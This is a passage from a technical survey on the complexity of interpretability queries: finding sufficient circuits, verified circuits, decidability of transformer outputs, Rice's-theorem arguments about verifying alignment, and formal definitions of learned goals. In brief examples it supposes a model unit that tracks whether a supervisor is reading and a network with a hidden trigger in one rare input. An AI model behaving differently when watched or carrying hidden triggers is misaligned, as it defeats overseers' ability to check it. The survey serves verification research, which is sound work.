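| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
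| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | coW[1]-hard, but FPT in the size of $H$ |
| Gnostic neurons | in P | open | |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | in P | open | |

The local sufficient-circuit query, which covers only given inputs, is in NP, so a computer can translate it into a satisfiability formula in polynomial time and pass it to a SAT solver. SAT solvers often handle large formulas quickly, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The global query, which covers all inputs, has no such polynomial-time translation unless $\Sigma_2^p$ collapses into NP.

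Adolfi and colleagues also use this gap to explain some "interpretability illusions", cases in which a circuit matches its model on test data but not elsewhere. The gap can only be part of the explanation, as they acknowledge. Even if circuits were easy to find, a match on a finite list of inputs would not guarantee a match on other inputs. The theorem shows that it is harder to find a circuit that matches the model on every input than one that matches it on a finite list.

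Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time method can approximate the smallest sufficient circuit to within a fixed number of units, or to within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. This holds even if the method can use randomness or make rare errors. These results alone do not rule out a method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as the smallest.

Robustness is easier to decide when $H$ is small. If $H$ has 10 units, there are at most 1,024 subsets to remove, and for a single input each takes one forward pass, however large the network is. For all possible inputs, the corresponding proof also requires the number of input units to be small. Adolfi and colleagues list as open whether a small $H$ is enough by itself. The 3-SAT network from the previous section shows that it is not, unless P = NP. Suppose the output copies $h$, and $H$ contains only $h$. Removing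 $h$ makes the output 0 everywhere, so the output is robust exactly when no input makes $h$ fire. Deciding that is coNP-complete, even though $H$ has only one unit.

### A reduction from cliques to circuits

Adolfi and colleagues prove that sufficient circuits are hard to find by reducing from Clique, the problem of finding $k$ nodes in a graph that are all joined to each other. A version of the reduction goes as follows.

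The network has one input unit, and we set it to 1. The next layer has one unit for each node of the graph, which copies the input. The third layer has one unit for each edge. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the units for nodes $a$ and $b$, the unit for the edge between them computes

$$e_{ab} = \mathrm{relu}(v_a + v_b - 1).$$

Its value is 1 if both node units are present and 0 if either is missing. A clique of $k$ nodes has $k(k-1)/2$ edges, and the output unit tests whether the edge units add up to at least that number:

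$$y = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum e_{ab} - \big(\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2} - 1\big)\Big).$$

We count any positive $y$ as the verdict 1. The whole network gives this verdict if the graph has at least $k(k-1)/2$ edges. A graph with fewer edges cannot contain the clique, so we can exclude it at the start.

Now we ask for a circuit that gives the same verdict with at most

$$u = 2 + k + \tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

units. It needs the input unit, the output unit and at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge units whose end nodes are also in the circuit. This leaves room for at most $k$ node units. Fewer than $k$ nodes have too few edges between them, so the circuit must contain exactly $k$ nodes, and every pair of them must be joined. In the other direction, any clique of $k$ nodes gives a circuit of the permitted size. An algorithm that finds small sufficient circuits therefore also finds cliques.

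For $k = 3$, a graph with nodes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and edges $ab$, $bc$, $ac$ and $cd$ gives a network of 10 units, and the circuit may have 8. If we keep $a$, $b$ and $c$ with their three edges, then $y = \mathrm{relu}(3-2) = 1$, which is the right verdict. If we keep $b$, $c$ and $d$ instead, only two edges remain and $y = \mathrm{relu}(2-2) = 0$. If we delete the edge $ac$ from the graph, no triangle is left. The new network has 9 units and still gives the verdict 1, but it needs all nine, so no circuit of 8 units gives that verdict.

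The construction also shows why the problem stays hard for small circuits in shallow networks. The network has four layers, one input unit, one output unit and weights of 0 or 1. For $k = 10$, the circuit may have 57 units and the largest constant term is 44, whether the graph has a hundred nodes or a million. Only the network's width and total number of units grow with the graph. The reduction therefore keeps the parameters small, as W[1]-hardness requires. If FPT ≠ W[1], no efficient algorithm exists for small parameters.

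For patching, Adolfi and colleagues start from a different graph problem, Dominating Set, which asks for $k$ nodes such that every other node is adjacent to at least one of them. This problem is complete for W[2], a class that contains W[1] and that most theorists expect to be larger.

### Finding one breaking point

A circuit is minimal if no smaller set of its own units also matches the network. Adolfi and colleagues weaken this condition to one that an efficient algorithm can meet. A quasi-minimal circuit matches the network and contains at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal destroys the match. The other units may be unnecessary.

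Binary search finds such a circuit. We put the units in some order and consider removing the first $i$ of them. The network matches if we remove none and, except in trivial cases, fails to match if we remove all of them. We then test the midpoint. If the network still matches without the first half, we search the second half of the order, and otherwise the first half. We keep halving the range between a position that matches and a later one that fails until the two are adjacent. The matching position gives the circuit, and the next unit in the order is the breaking point. For one input and a network of 1,000 units, this takes 10 forward passes.

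The result depends heavily on the order in which units are removed. If the network cannot do without the first unit, every test may fail. The search then returns the entire network with that unit as its breaking point, even if hundreds of other units do nothing. Removing units that seem unimportant first, such as those with small weights or gradients, can make a smaller circuit more likely.

This helps to explain why practical methods for finding circuits work as well as they do. A 2023 algorithm by Conmy and colleagues goes through a model's components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues consider it unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard. They think it finds interesting circuits because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which have some of the same uses as minimal circuits. A researcher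 can run a quasi-minimal circuit on its own and can break it by removing its known breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues attribute three familiar complaints about such methods to the same cause: the circuits often fail to match the model on new inputs, contain superfluous parts, and vary a great deal with the task and settings.

However, the NP-completeness result for minimal circuits applies only when the circuit must also be below a given size. If any size is allowed, the paper lists the complexity of finding a minimal circuit for one input as an open problem. A fast algorithm for this case may exist, even if deleting components one at a time is not one.

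All these results are for multilayer perceptrons in which every neuron counts as a separate unit, and some of the constructions use only inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. The queries also require the circuit's output to equal the network's exactly, whereas researchers usually tolerate a small difference. Adolfi and colleagues note that continuous outputs do not necessarily change the complexity, and they suggest studying approximate agreement in future work. The choice of units can make a large practical difference. Many image networks use filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. A network with eight filters has only 256 possible circuits if each filter counts as one unit.

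### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that match a network on infinitely many inputs, though not all. They take a few images and let every pixel vary by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. A circuit is faithful if, on every resulting image, its score for the correct class is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's.

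To check this, they place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed the same image to both. A verifier, which is a program that proves statements about every input in a region, then determines whether the two scores can differ by more than $\delta$. A second check concerns the units outside the circuit. Setting these units to zero or to their average can produce combinations of values that never occur in the network, so this check lets them take any values the network would give them on inputs from a chosen region.

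Each such check is a search of the kind that the previous section showed to be hard, since the problem remains NP-hard on every region that contains a ball. The number of checks therefore matters much more than it does when a check is a single forward pass, and it depends on how minimal the circuit has to be. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality, and illustrate them with a network that has two inputs of 0 or 1 and six components:

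$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

$\oplus$ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. Equal components cancel in pairs, so the output is $x_2$.

| Circuit | Requirement, besides matching the network | Example | Checks for $n$ components |
|---|---|---|---|
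| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | $v_1$ to $v_5$ | about $\log_2 n$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | at most about $n^2/2$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | $n$, if matching is monotonic |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | $v_1$ | exponential in the worst case |

Testing components one at a time can mislead, as the locally minimal example shows. The components $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, so removing both leaves $v_1$ and doesn't change the output. But removing any one of the three changes it, which makes all three seem essential.

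Such traps disappear if matching is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a matching circuit never spoils the match. Deleting every removable component in a single pass then produces a subset-minimal circuit. Matching is not monotonic in the XOR network, because $v_1$ matches but $v_1$ together with $v_2$ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that matching is monotonic if a circuit has to pass both kinds of check and the network meets a further condition. Whenever one input produces certain values in some units and another input produces certain values in other units, a single input must be able to produce all these values together. Few networks with several layers can satisfy this condition. The values in the first layer determine those in the second, so the first-layer values of one image cannot occur with different second-layer values from another image.

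Monotonicity also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal breaks the full network, and every matching circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The smallest set that meets this requirement is a smallest matching circuit. If we know only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues calculated this limit for 50 images of handwritten digits, using blocking sets of up to three components. None of the circuits they found was smaller than its limit. Some circuits from the one-pass method were exactly that size, so they are the smallest possible, provided that matching is monotonic.

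The paper's main experiment compares two versions of the one-pass method. One tests a circuit on the sample images only, and the other uses the verifier to cover their neighbourhoods as well. Both set the removed units to zero. Each run used three images, and each network had at least 100 runs.

| Task | Units in the network | Circuit size, samples only | Circuits that hold in the neighbourhoods, samples only | Circuit size, verified | Time, verified |
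|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |

(The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but its three layers have 13, 11 and 10.) The verified circuits hold throughout the neighbourhoods by construction and are only slightly larger than the others. They take far longer to find, whereas the sampling version took less than a third of a second on average for every network. The check on outside units gave similar results. When the method simply set those units to zero or to their average, 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits passed. Finding a verified circuit for the photographs took about an hour and a half.

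The low percentages in the table depend on the size of the neighbourhoods. On the runway images, 62 per cent of the sampled circuits hold when each pixel may change by 0.001, but only 2 per cent do at 0.01. Larger neighbourhoods also require larger circuits. For the digits, a verified circuit has about 16 of the 34 neurons at a pixel change of 0.01 and about 29 at 0.05, so at 0.05 there is little benefit in studying the circuit instead of the whole network.

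The one-pass method checks each unit once, and the checks averaged 18 to 41 seconds in these experiments. At 18 seconds per check, a network with a million units would take about 208 days, even if its size did not slow each check. Binary search would need only 20 checks, but would be guaranteed to find just one breaking point. According to Hadad and colleagues, verifiers can now handle moderately large image networks but still have major difficulties with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

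Even a verified circuit may fail on images outside the chosen neighbourhoods. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) measures the difference between covering some inputs and covering all of them in a related problem, deciding which input variables a fixed system does not need. In one example, a digit classifier reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out images, but preserving them on all $4^{16}$ combinations takes 15. When a compact Boolean circuit describes the system, checking whether it can do without even one input variable is coNP-complete.

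These theorems are about removing inputs and do not yield a result about a network's internal abstractions. Simas proves that if every combination of input values can occur, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves the system's decisions, and every other sufficient set contains it. That theorem has no counterpart for circuits, because in the XOR network $v_1$ alone is a sufficient circuit and so is the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$, although they have no component in common.

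### Parts and purposes

An algorithm that answers one of these circuit queries returns a set of units, a number, or a yes or no, none of which describes what the units are for. Someone who knows that $v_1$ alone reproduces the output of the XOR network still doesn't know whether $x_2$ stands for a paper's length or its font size.

The same gap can matter for safety. Suppose a small circuit is sufficient for a language model's honest answers on a list of test questions, and one of its units is active on all of them. The unit might respond to questions about facts or to signs that a supervisor is reading, and the circuit is sufficient either way. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to find out which other inputs activate the unit and what the model does when the unit is inactive, neither of which the sufficient-circuit query covers.

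Conversely, a small circuit can be hard to find even when the purpose of every unit is known. In the clique network, we assigned each hidden unit to a node or an edge ourselves, and we know that the network computes whether the graph has at least $k(k-1)/2$ edges. Finding the smallest circuit that gives the same verdict is still NP-hard. The hardness of finding minimal circuits therefore does not prove that a network's function, let alone its goal, is hard to discover.

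## From classifiers to language models

The networks in the preceding sections take a fixed number of features as input and output one classification. A language model takes a text as input and generates another by running the same network many times. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network, usually a transformer, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule selects one token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Inside a transformer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons process each position separately.

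Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed model as a system made up of a transformer, a decoding rule and a context manager. The transformer's context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once. The context manager chooses what goes into the window when the text outgrows it, and may also call tools, for instance to run code. Some theorems are about the transformer alone and others are about the whole system.

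### Four differences

The first difference is that a language model's output could mean the probabilities for the next token, the token chosen, the whole reply, or the actions an agent takes through its tools. If it means the next token, and the most likely token is always chosen, the queries about input features apply almost unchanged. If it means the whole reply, nearly any change to the prompt alters some word, so the query has to specify which property of the reply matters, such as whether it is a refusal.

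The phrase "all inputs" also means something different for language models. Texts have no maximum length unless a context window imposes one. In a conversation, later inputs include the model's earlier replies and the user's responses to them.

Third, real models store each number in a fixed number of bits and have a fixed context window. Many theorems let the precision, the window or both grow with the length of the text, and their conclusions depend on that growth.

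Finally, a language model's behaviour is often random. Apart from rounding, softmax, the usual formula for token probabilities, gives every token some chance, so under plain sampling every short text is a possible reply to every prompt. The useful question is therefore how likely a model is to write a certain sentence, not whether it can. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) studies the probability that a sampled reply to a given prompt, up to a maximum length, falls in a set of undesired replies. It assumes an oracle that labels any reply as harmful or harmless. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats generation as a random process and checks probabilistic statements about several steps of it.

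When a model samples its output at random, even a question about a single prompt can be hard to answer exactly. Suppose a model writes $n$ random bits and then a 1 if the bits satisfy a certain formula, or a 0 if they don't. A transformer can do this by using attention heads to copy the bits to the last position and perceptrons there to evaluate the formula, as in the 3-SAT network. The probability of a final 1 is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$, so computing it exactly is #P-hard.

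The probability that a model gives a particular kind of reply to a given prompt is easy to estimate. About 18,500 sampled replies give it to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the model. To show with the same confidence that a harmful reply has a probability below one in a million, a developer needs about three million replies, all of them harmless. These estimates apply to only one prompt, so the developer still has to search over prompts.

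### Texts of any length

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given transformer output 1, which is the transformer version of the question about $h$. Its transformers are encoders, which read a text once and give one answer, so they are still classifiers. The paper leaves out encoder-decoder models because they are so expressive that almost every such question about them is easily shown to be undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs.

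Checking a sufficient reason leads to the same question. In one of the paper's examples, certain suspicious words guarantee that a spam filter rejects a message exactly when the filter accepts no message containing all of them.

If texts can have any length, the question is undecidable for encoders too. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether tiles from a finite set of types can form a finite arrangement that has a prescribed first and last tile and obeys rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The tiles and rules can be chosen so that each row records a step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer with unlimited memory, and a valid arrangement exists exactly when the machine halts. Whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts is undecidable. A text can list the tiles row by row. The transformer computes the row and column of each tile, uses attention heads to look up its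 neighbours, and outputs 1 if every pair obeys the rules. The proof needs texts of any length because the machine may run for any number of steps. It also needs enough precision to number the positions, and the number of bits required grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length.

The heads in this proof use hardmax, which attends only to the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax, which spreads attention over all positions, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left that case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can test whether the counts of different tokens in a text satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, if $x$ is the number of a's and $y$ the number of b's, a text with three a's and two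 b's satisfies $x^2 = 2y^2 + 1$, because $9 = 8 + 1$. Deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved undecidable. Here, too, the texts can be arbitrarily long, and the precision grows with them.

With fixed precision, the question becomes decidable but can remain extremely hard. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, consider transformers in which each head picks exactly one position. They first build one that accepts only texts containing a complete count, such as 0000, 0001 and so on up to 1111, with a tile after each number. At each separator, a head finds the previous separator and checks that the number has gone up by one. Another head can find the last place where the same number occurred, which is the same column in the row above. With $n$-bit numbers,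 a small transformer can therefore check tilings $2^n$ columns wide. Such tilings can record computations that use exponential memory, and the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with that much memory. EXPSPACE is provably larger than P, so the problem is intractable without assuming a conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

The result holds even if attention heads can use only earlier positions, as in most language models. Deciding whether two such transformers accept exactly the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. However, Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work.

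| Transformer | Text length | Precision | Does any text give output 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with hardmax | Unlimited | Grows with length | Undecidable |
| Two softmax layers, no word order | Unlimited | Grows with length | Undecidable |
| One position per head | Unlimited | Fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Encoder, arbitrary position codes | Unlimited | Fixed | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Encoder with hardmax | At most $n$ | Grows with length | NP-complete |

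The last row measures running time against $n$. If we instead measure it against the number of digits in $n$, which is 7 for a limit of a million tokens, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP for searches that may take exponential time. Measuring against $n$ suits language models better, since reading a million tokens takes at least a million steps. By this measure, limiting the text length puts the problem back in the same complexity class as the question about $h$.

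### What a fixed window changes

The EXPSPACE proof relies on texts too long for any real model to read. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers of size polynomial in $n$ whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens, which is more than four billion for $n = 5$. With a context window of a million tokens, such a transformer would output 0 on every text that fits.

With a fixed window, questions about the transformer's output are decidable, because an algorithm can try every text. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a window of 10, there are $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ full-length texts. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of full-length texts has 4,699 digits.

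Questions about generation are also decidable if nothing outside the window affects it. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes generation as a finite-state Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Each state is one possible content of the window. If the small model above always picks the most likely token, it must stop or start repeating itself within about $10^{20}$ steps. If it samples instead, linear equations determine the probability of ever reaching an undesired state, but they have one unknown for each of the roughly $10^{20}$ states.

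Most of these states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that natural language allows only about $T b^{K-1}$ contexts, where $T$ is the vocabulary size, $K$ the window length and $b$ the typical number of plausible next words. For $T = 100$, $K = 10$ and $b = 10$, this is $10^{11}$ contexts, which the same computer could test in under two minutes. For the larger model, the estimate still has more than 1,000 digits. A check restricted to plausible text would also miss nonsense strings that an attacker might use.

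### Memory outside the window

A model can use the text it writes as working memory, and how much it can compute depends on how much of that text it can reread. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) studies transformers that have a fixed number of parameters and bits but can write as many intermediate tokens as they need. With a context window of length $s(n)$ for inputs of length $n$, these transformers solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to $s(n)$. They can simulate every Turing machine only if the window can grow without limit. The one known construction with a truly fixed softmax transformer is exponentially slower than the machine it simulates and needs precision proportional to the machine's running time, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*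 (2026).

When the window is fixed, what the system can compute depends on the context manager. Cui and colleagues show that a manager that replaces older text with a summary gives the system only a constant amount of memory, however long the input. A sliding window that removes one token and appends another at each step gives it memory proportional to the input. If the manager can run arbitrary programs on a computer with unlimited memory, the system can compute anything computable, whatever the transformer does.

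Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested gemini-1.5-pro-001. They reduced a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine, to 2,027 rules for rewriting text, and found a prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly. Text outside the model's context window serves as the machine's unlimited tape. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights can also apply every rule correctly. A network with random weights has learned no goals, so a system's universality is not evidence about its goals.

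### Rice's theorem and alignment

Questions about a system can again be undecidable if the system is universal, and several papers conclude from this that nobody can verify alignment. They rely on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what output a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

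In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume a judge function that approves or rejects any output for a given input. They call a model aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Alignment in this sense is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model has it.

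CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, gives the proof in a few lines of code. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q halts, so an algorithm that could recognise unsafe programs would solve the halting problem.

The proof works only if the verifier has to accept programs that contain an arbitrary Q. A transformer that computes one token performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so it can't contain a Q that might run forever. CSER similarly argues that developers study particular programs and can design an AI system so that it doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. But if a fixed system is universal, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the system will ever write a given word, because a prompt can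 contain Q.

As a remedy, Melo and colleagues propose building systems that always halt. If a network always halts and its input has $L$ bits, a verifier can check all $2^L$ inputs. It takes less computation to add a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces a rejected output with a harmless one. An agent that calls the model in a loop may still never halt, so they would also limit the number of steps, for instance with a counter. They point out that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. Their definition has little to do with goals, since the filter makes any halting model "aligned" without changing anything inside the model.

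Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that verification remains difficult even for machines that always halt. Exhaustive search can certify one fixed, finite system, but this check is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Certifying a property for finite systems of every size is undecidable, by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. Gumbau Mezquita also derives from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can always predict whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next rewrite.

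The first objection is sound, and Melo and colleagues call the exhaustive check intractable. The other two again concern unlimited classes, but a developer who has to certify one model with a fixed window doesn't need a guarantee for systems of every size. If an update produces another network with a fixed window, checking that network is also decidable, though it takes just as much computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites such results against a general certification procedure, but also acknowledges that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

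Rice's theorem also doesn't cover mechanistic questions. Programs that compute the same function can differ in their internal states, so Melo and colleagues are mistaken to list whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state as a semantic property. Whether an arbitrary program reaches a given state is still undecidable, but proving this takes a separate reduction, such as a program that runs another program and enters the state only if that program halts. Gumbau Mezquita notes that structural properties fall outside the theorem, and holds that safety depends on what a system does rather than on its code. Anyone who defines a goal partly by a model's internals can't rely on the theorem without such a reduction.

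### Circuits inside a transformer

The circuit theorems carry over more directly because, as Adolfi and colleagues note, multilayer perceptrons are a key component of transformers. We can build the clique network from the previous section into a transformer whose input is a single token and whose attention heads all output zero. Each perceptron adds its results to a running vector that the later layers read. The first perceptron contains the node units, the second the edge units and the third the output unit. Finding the smallest set of perceptron units that preserves the verdict is then as hard as finding a clique. The construction omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers, and needs weights chosen for the purpose.

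The units here are neurons, but researchers often treat whole attention heads as units. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. A hardness proof for searching these sets would need a reduction in which heads represent the nodes and edges. It would also have to specify whether a head is removed everywhere or only at certain positions in the text.

Learned features raise a different problem because they are not listed in the model's weights. They are directions in the model's activations, which researchers often find by training a second network. Deciding whether any input activates a given direction is the same as the question about linear probes, which is NP-complete. Finding a smallest circuit of features is a query only if the query's input includes a list of features, and two lists for the same model may give different answers.

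A circuit query about whole conversations has to define what counts as a match. A circuit could match the model's next token at every point of a given transcript, which takes one forward pass per token to check. If the circuit writes its own replies instead, one different token changes everything it reads afterwards. If replies are sampled, a match would mean similar probabilities for entire replies, and the user's messages would depend on what the model happened to write. Deciding whether some user strategy leads to a harmful reply with probability at least one half then involves user choices that alternate with chance events. Problems of this form are PSPACE-complete in general, even when the conversation has a fixed maximum length.

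## What a question about a learned goal must specify

Every query in the preceding sections was about a defined property, such as whether a unit fires or whether a circuit gives the same output as the whole network. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a goal. In cognitive science, the word can mean the job that a system does. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme to neural networks, and at its top level a system's goal is a desired transformation of inputs into outputs. A pocket calculator has a goal in this sense. This definition is too broad for a safety researcher, who wants to know which of the many things a model does are things it aims at.

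A question about a learned goal has to specify the system, the candidate goals, a rule for when the system has one of them, and the inputs that the rule covers. The literature contains several such rules. A network that steers a mouse through a maze containing a piece of cheese is a simple example for all of them.

### Goals that fit the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that a given behaviour maximises. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a system has the goal $R$ if it always takes the action that leads to the highest total reward.

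Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to find reward functions that make a given policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) optimal when we can list every situation. The policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. A solution always exists, because every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero. The answer to "Does some reward function fit?" is therefore always yes, so a useful question has to specify a reward function $R$ or restrict which reward functions are allowed.

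A network that reads $n$ yes-or-no features of a maze can face $2^n$ situations, which is too many to list. Suppose $R$ gives 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right in every maze, and the network turns right exactly when the unit $h$ from the 3-SAT network fires. The network then maximises $R$ in every maze exactly when no input makes $h$ fire, which is coNP-complete to decide. Checking that $R$ fits $N$ recorded turns takes only $N$ comparisons. If the reward comes at the end of a long route, each comparison also requires finding the best route, and Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning is PSPACE-complete for environments with a compact description. If $R$ is not given and we ask whether any reward function with a short description fits, we have to search over reward functions as well as mazes.

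Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If the maze's controls were swapped so that "left" moved the mouse to the right, a mouse that wants the cheese would switch to the other action. A stone rolling down a slope doesn't adapt in this way.

A known theorem covers one version of this query. Suppose some of the network's inputs describe the maze and the others describe what each action does. The query is whether, for a given maze, changing the description of the actions can change the network's choice. It cannot if and only if the maze features alone are a sufficient reason for the choice. Barceló and colleagues proved that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, so deciding whether the choice can change is NP-complete. This link follows from the two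 definitions but appears in neither paper.

Many networks receive no description of what their actions do. If the controls were swapped, such a network would keep making the wrong turns until someone retrained it. Whether it meets the definition of an agent then depends on whether we count retraining as part of the system. If we do, each test of the definition requires a training run, and theorems about a fixed network don't apply.

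MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. For a single choice, their idea is to predict the system's actions from a utility function $U$ by the formula

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the system favours useful actions. They choose the $\beta$ that predicts best and compare the result with a uniform guess. Let $U$ be 1 for left and 0 for right. A mouse that always turns left scores 1 bit, one that turns left 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.53 bits, and one that turns left half the time scores 0.

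If a network makes one fixed choice in each of $2^n$ equally likely mazes, its exact score determines the fraction of mazes in which it turns left, so computing the score is #P-hard. But a few thousand random mazes are enough for a good estimate, because the score is an average and rare exceptions barely change it. A network that turns right in one maze out of $2^{300}$ has almost the same score as one that never turns right, though a developer who fears a hidden trigger wants to know about that one maze.

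### Goals inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. One maze-solving network might compare the lengths of several paths before each turn, while another looks up the same turns in a stored table. Both make the same choices in every maze, so no query about their outputs can show that only the first is an optimiser.

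Turning this definition into a query requires specifying what counts as a candidate plan, a score and an explicit representation. One way is to write down a simple search algorithm and ask whether some part of the network carries it out on every input. Answering this query would require searching over parts of the network, ways of translating activations into plans and scores, and inputs. The query has the same form as the one about circuits that match a network on all inputs, but the hardness theorem for those circuits doesn't automatically transfer, because the theorem doesn't deal with plans or scores.

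A narrower query is certainly hard. Suppose a researcher has already found a part of the network that searches for cheese, and wants to know whether that search ever controls the mouse. With the switch described earlier, we can build a network that follows the search when $h$ fires and a fixed habit otherwise. If the search and the habit would make different turns, deciding whether the search ever controls the mouse is NP-complete.

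Under another definition, a goal is an internal representation that redirects behaviour when someone alters it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to move a mouse through a maze to cheese. They found eleven channels, or grids of units, that track the cheese's location. By editing these channels, or by copying in values from a run with the cheese elsewhere, they could partly control where the mouse went. They also found that the network has several goals, which depend on the context. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did similar work on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained linear probes to read planned moves from the network's activations, and altered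 the activations to make the network follow a different plan.

Adolfi and colleagues use the term "circuit patching" for copying values from another run. If the task is to find at most $k$ units whose saved values produce the desired action on every maze in a list, then by their theorem the search is NP-complete and W[2]-hard in $k$. Testing channels that a researcher has already picked takes one run per maze.

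The query needs another condition before its answer counts as a goal. Copying the values of the last layer always transfers the action, because those values are the action. Editing a representation of the cheese should instead have effects that depend on where the mouse is, making it turn left in one corridor and right in another so that it ends up at the same square. A definition must therefore specify which layers qualify and in how many mazes the redirection has to work.

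| Rule for having a goal | What an algorithm has to search | Complexity of the query |
|---|---|---|
| Choices maximise a given reward | All inputs | coNP-complete for single choices |
| Choices adapt to the described effects of actions | All descriptions of the effects | NP-complete |
| A utility function predicts the choices | All inputs, for an exact score | #P-hard, but easy to estimate |
| Some part searches for high scores | Parts, translations and inputs | Undetermined until someone defines the terms |
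| A few units redirect the choices on given inputs | Subsets of units | NP-complete |

### Inferring goals from actions

Cognitive scientists have studied the complexity of goal inference itself. People often recognise each other's goals within seconds, and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models this ability as Bayesian inference. The observer knows how likely each action is given each goal, sees some actions, and infers the most probable goal. This is easy if the person has one goal at a time, because an algorithm can go through the actions in order and keep only the best explanation so far for each possible current goal.

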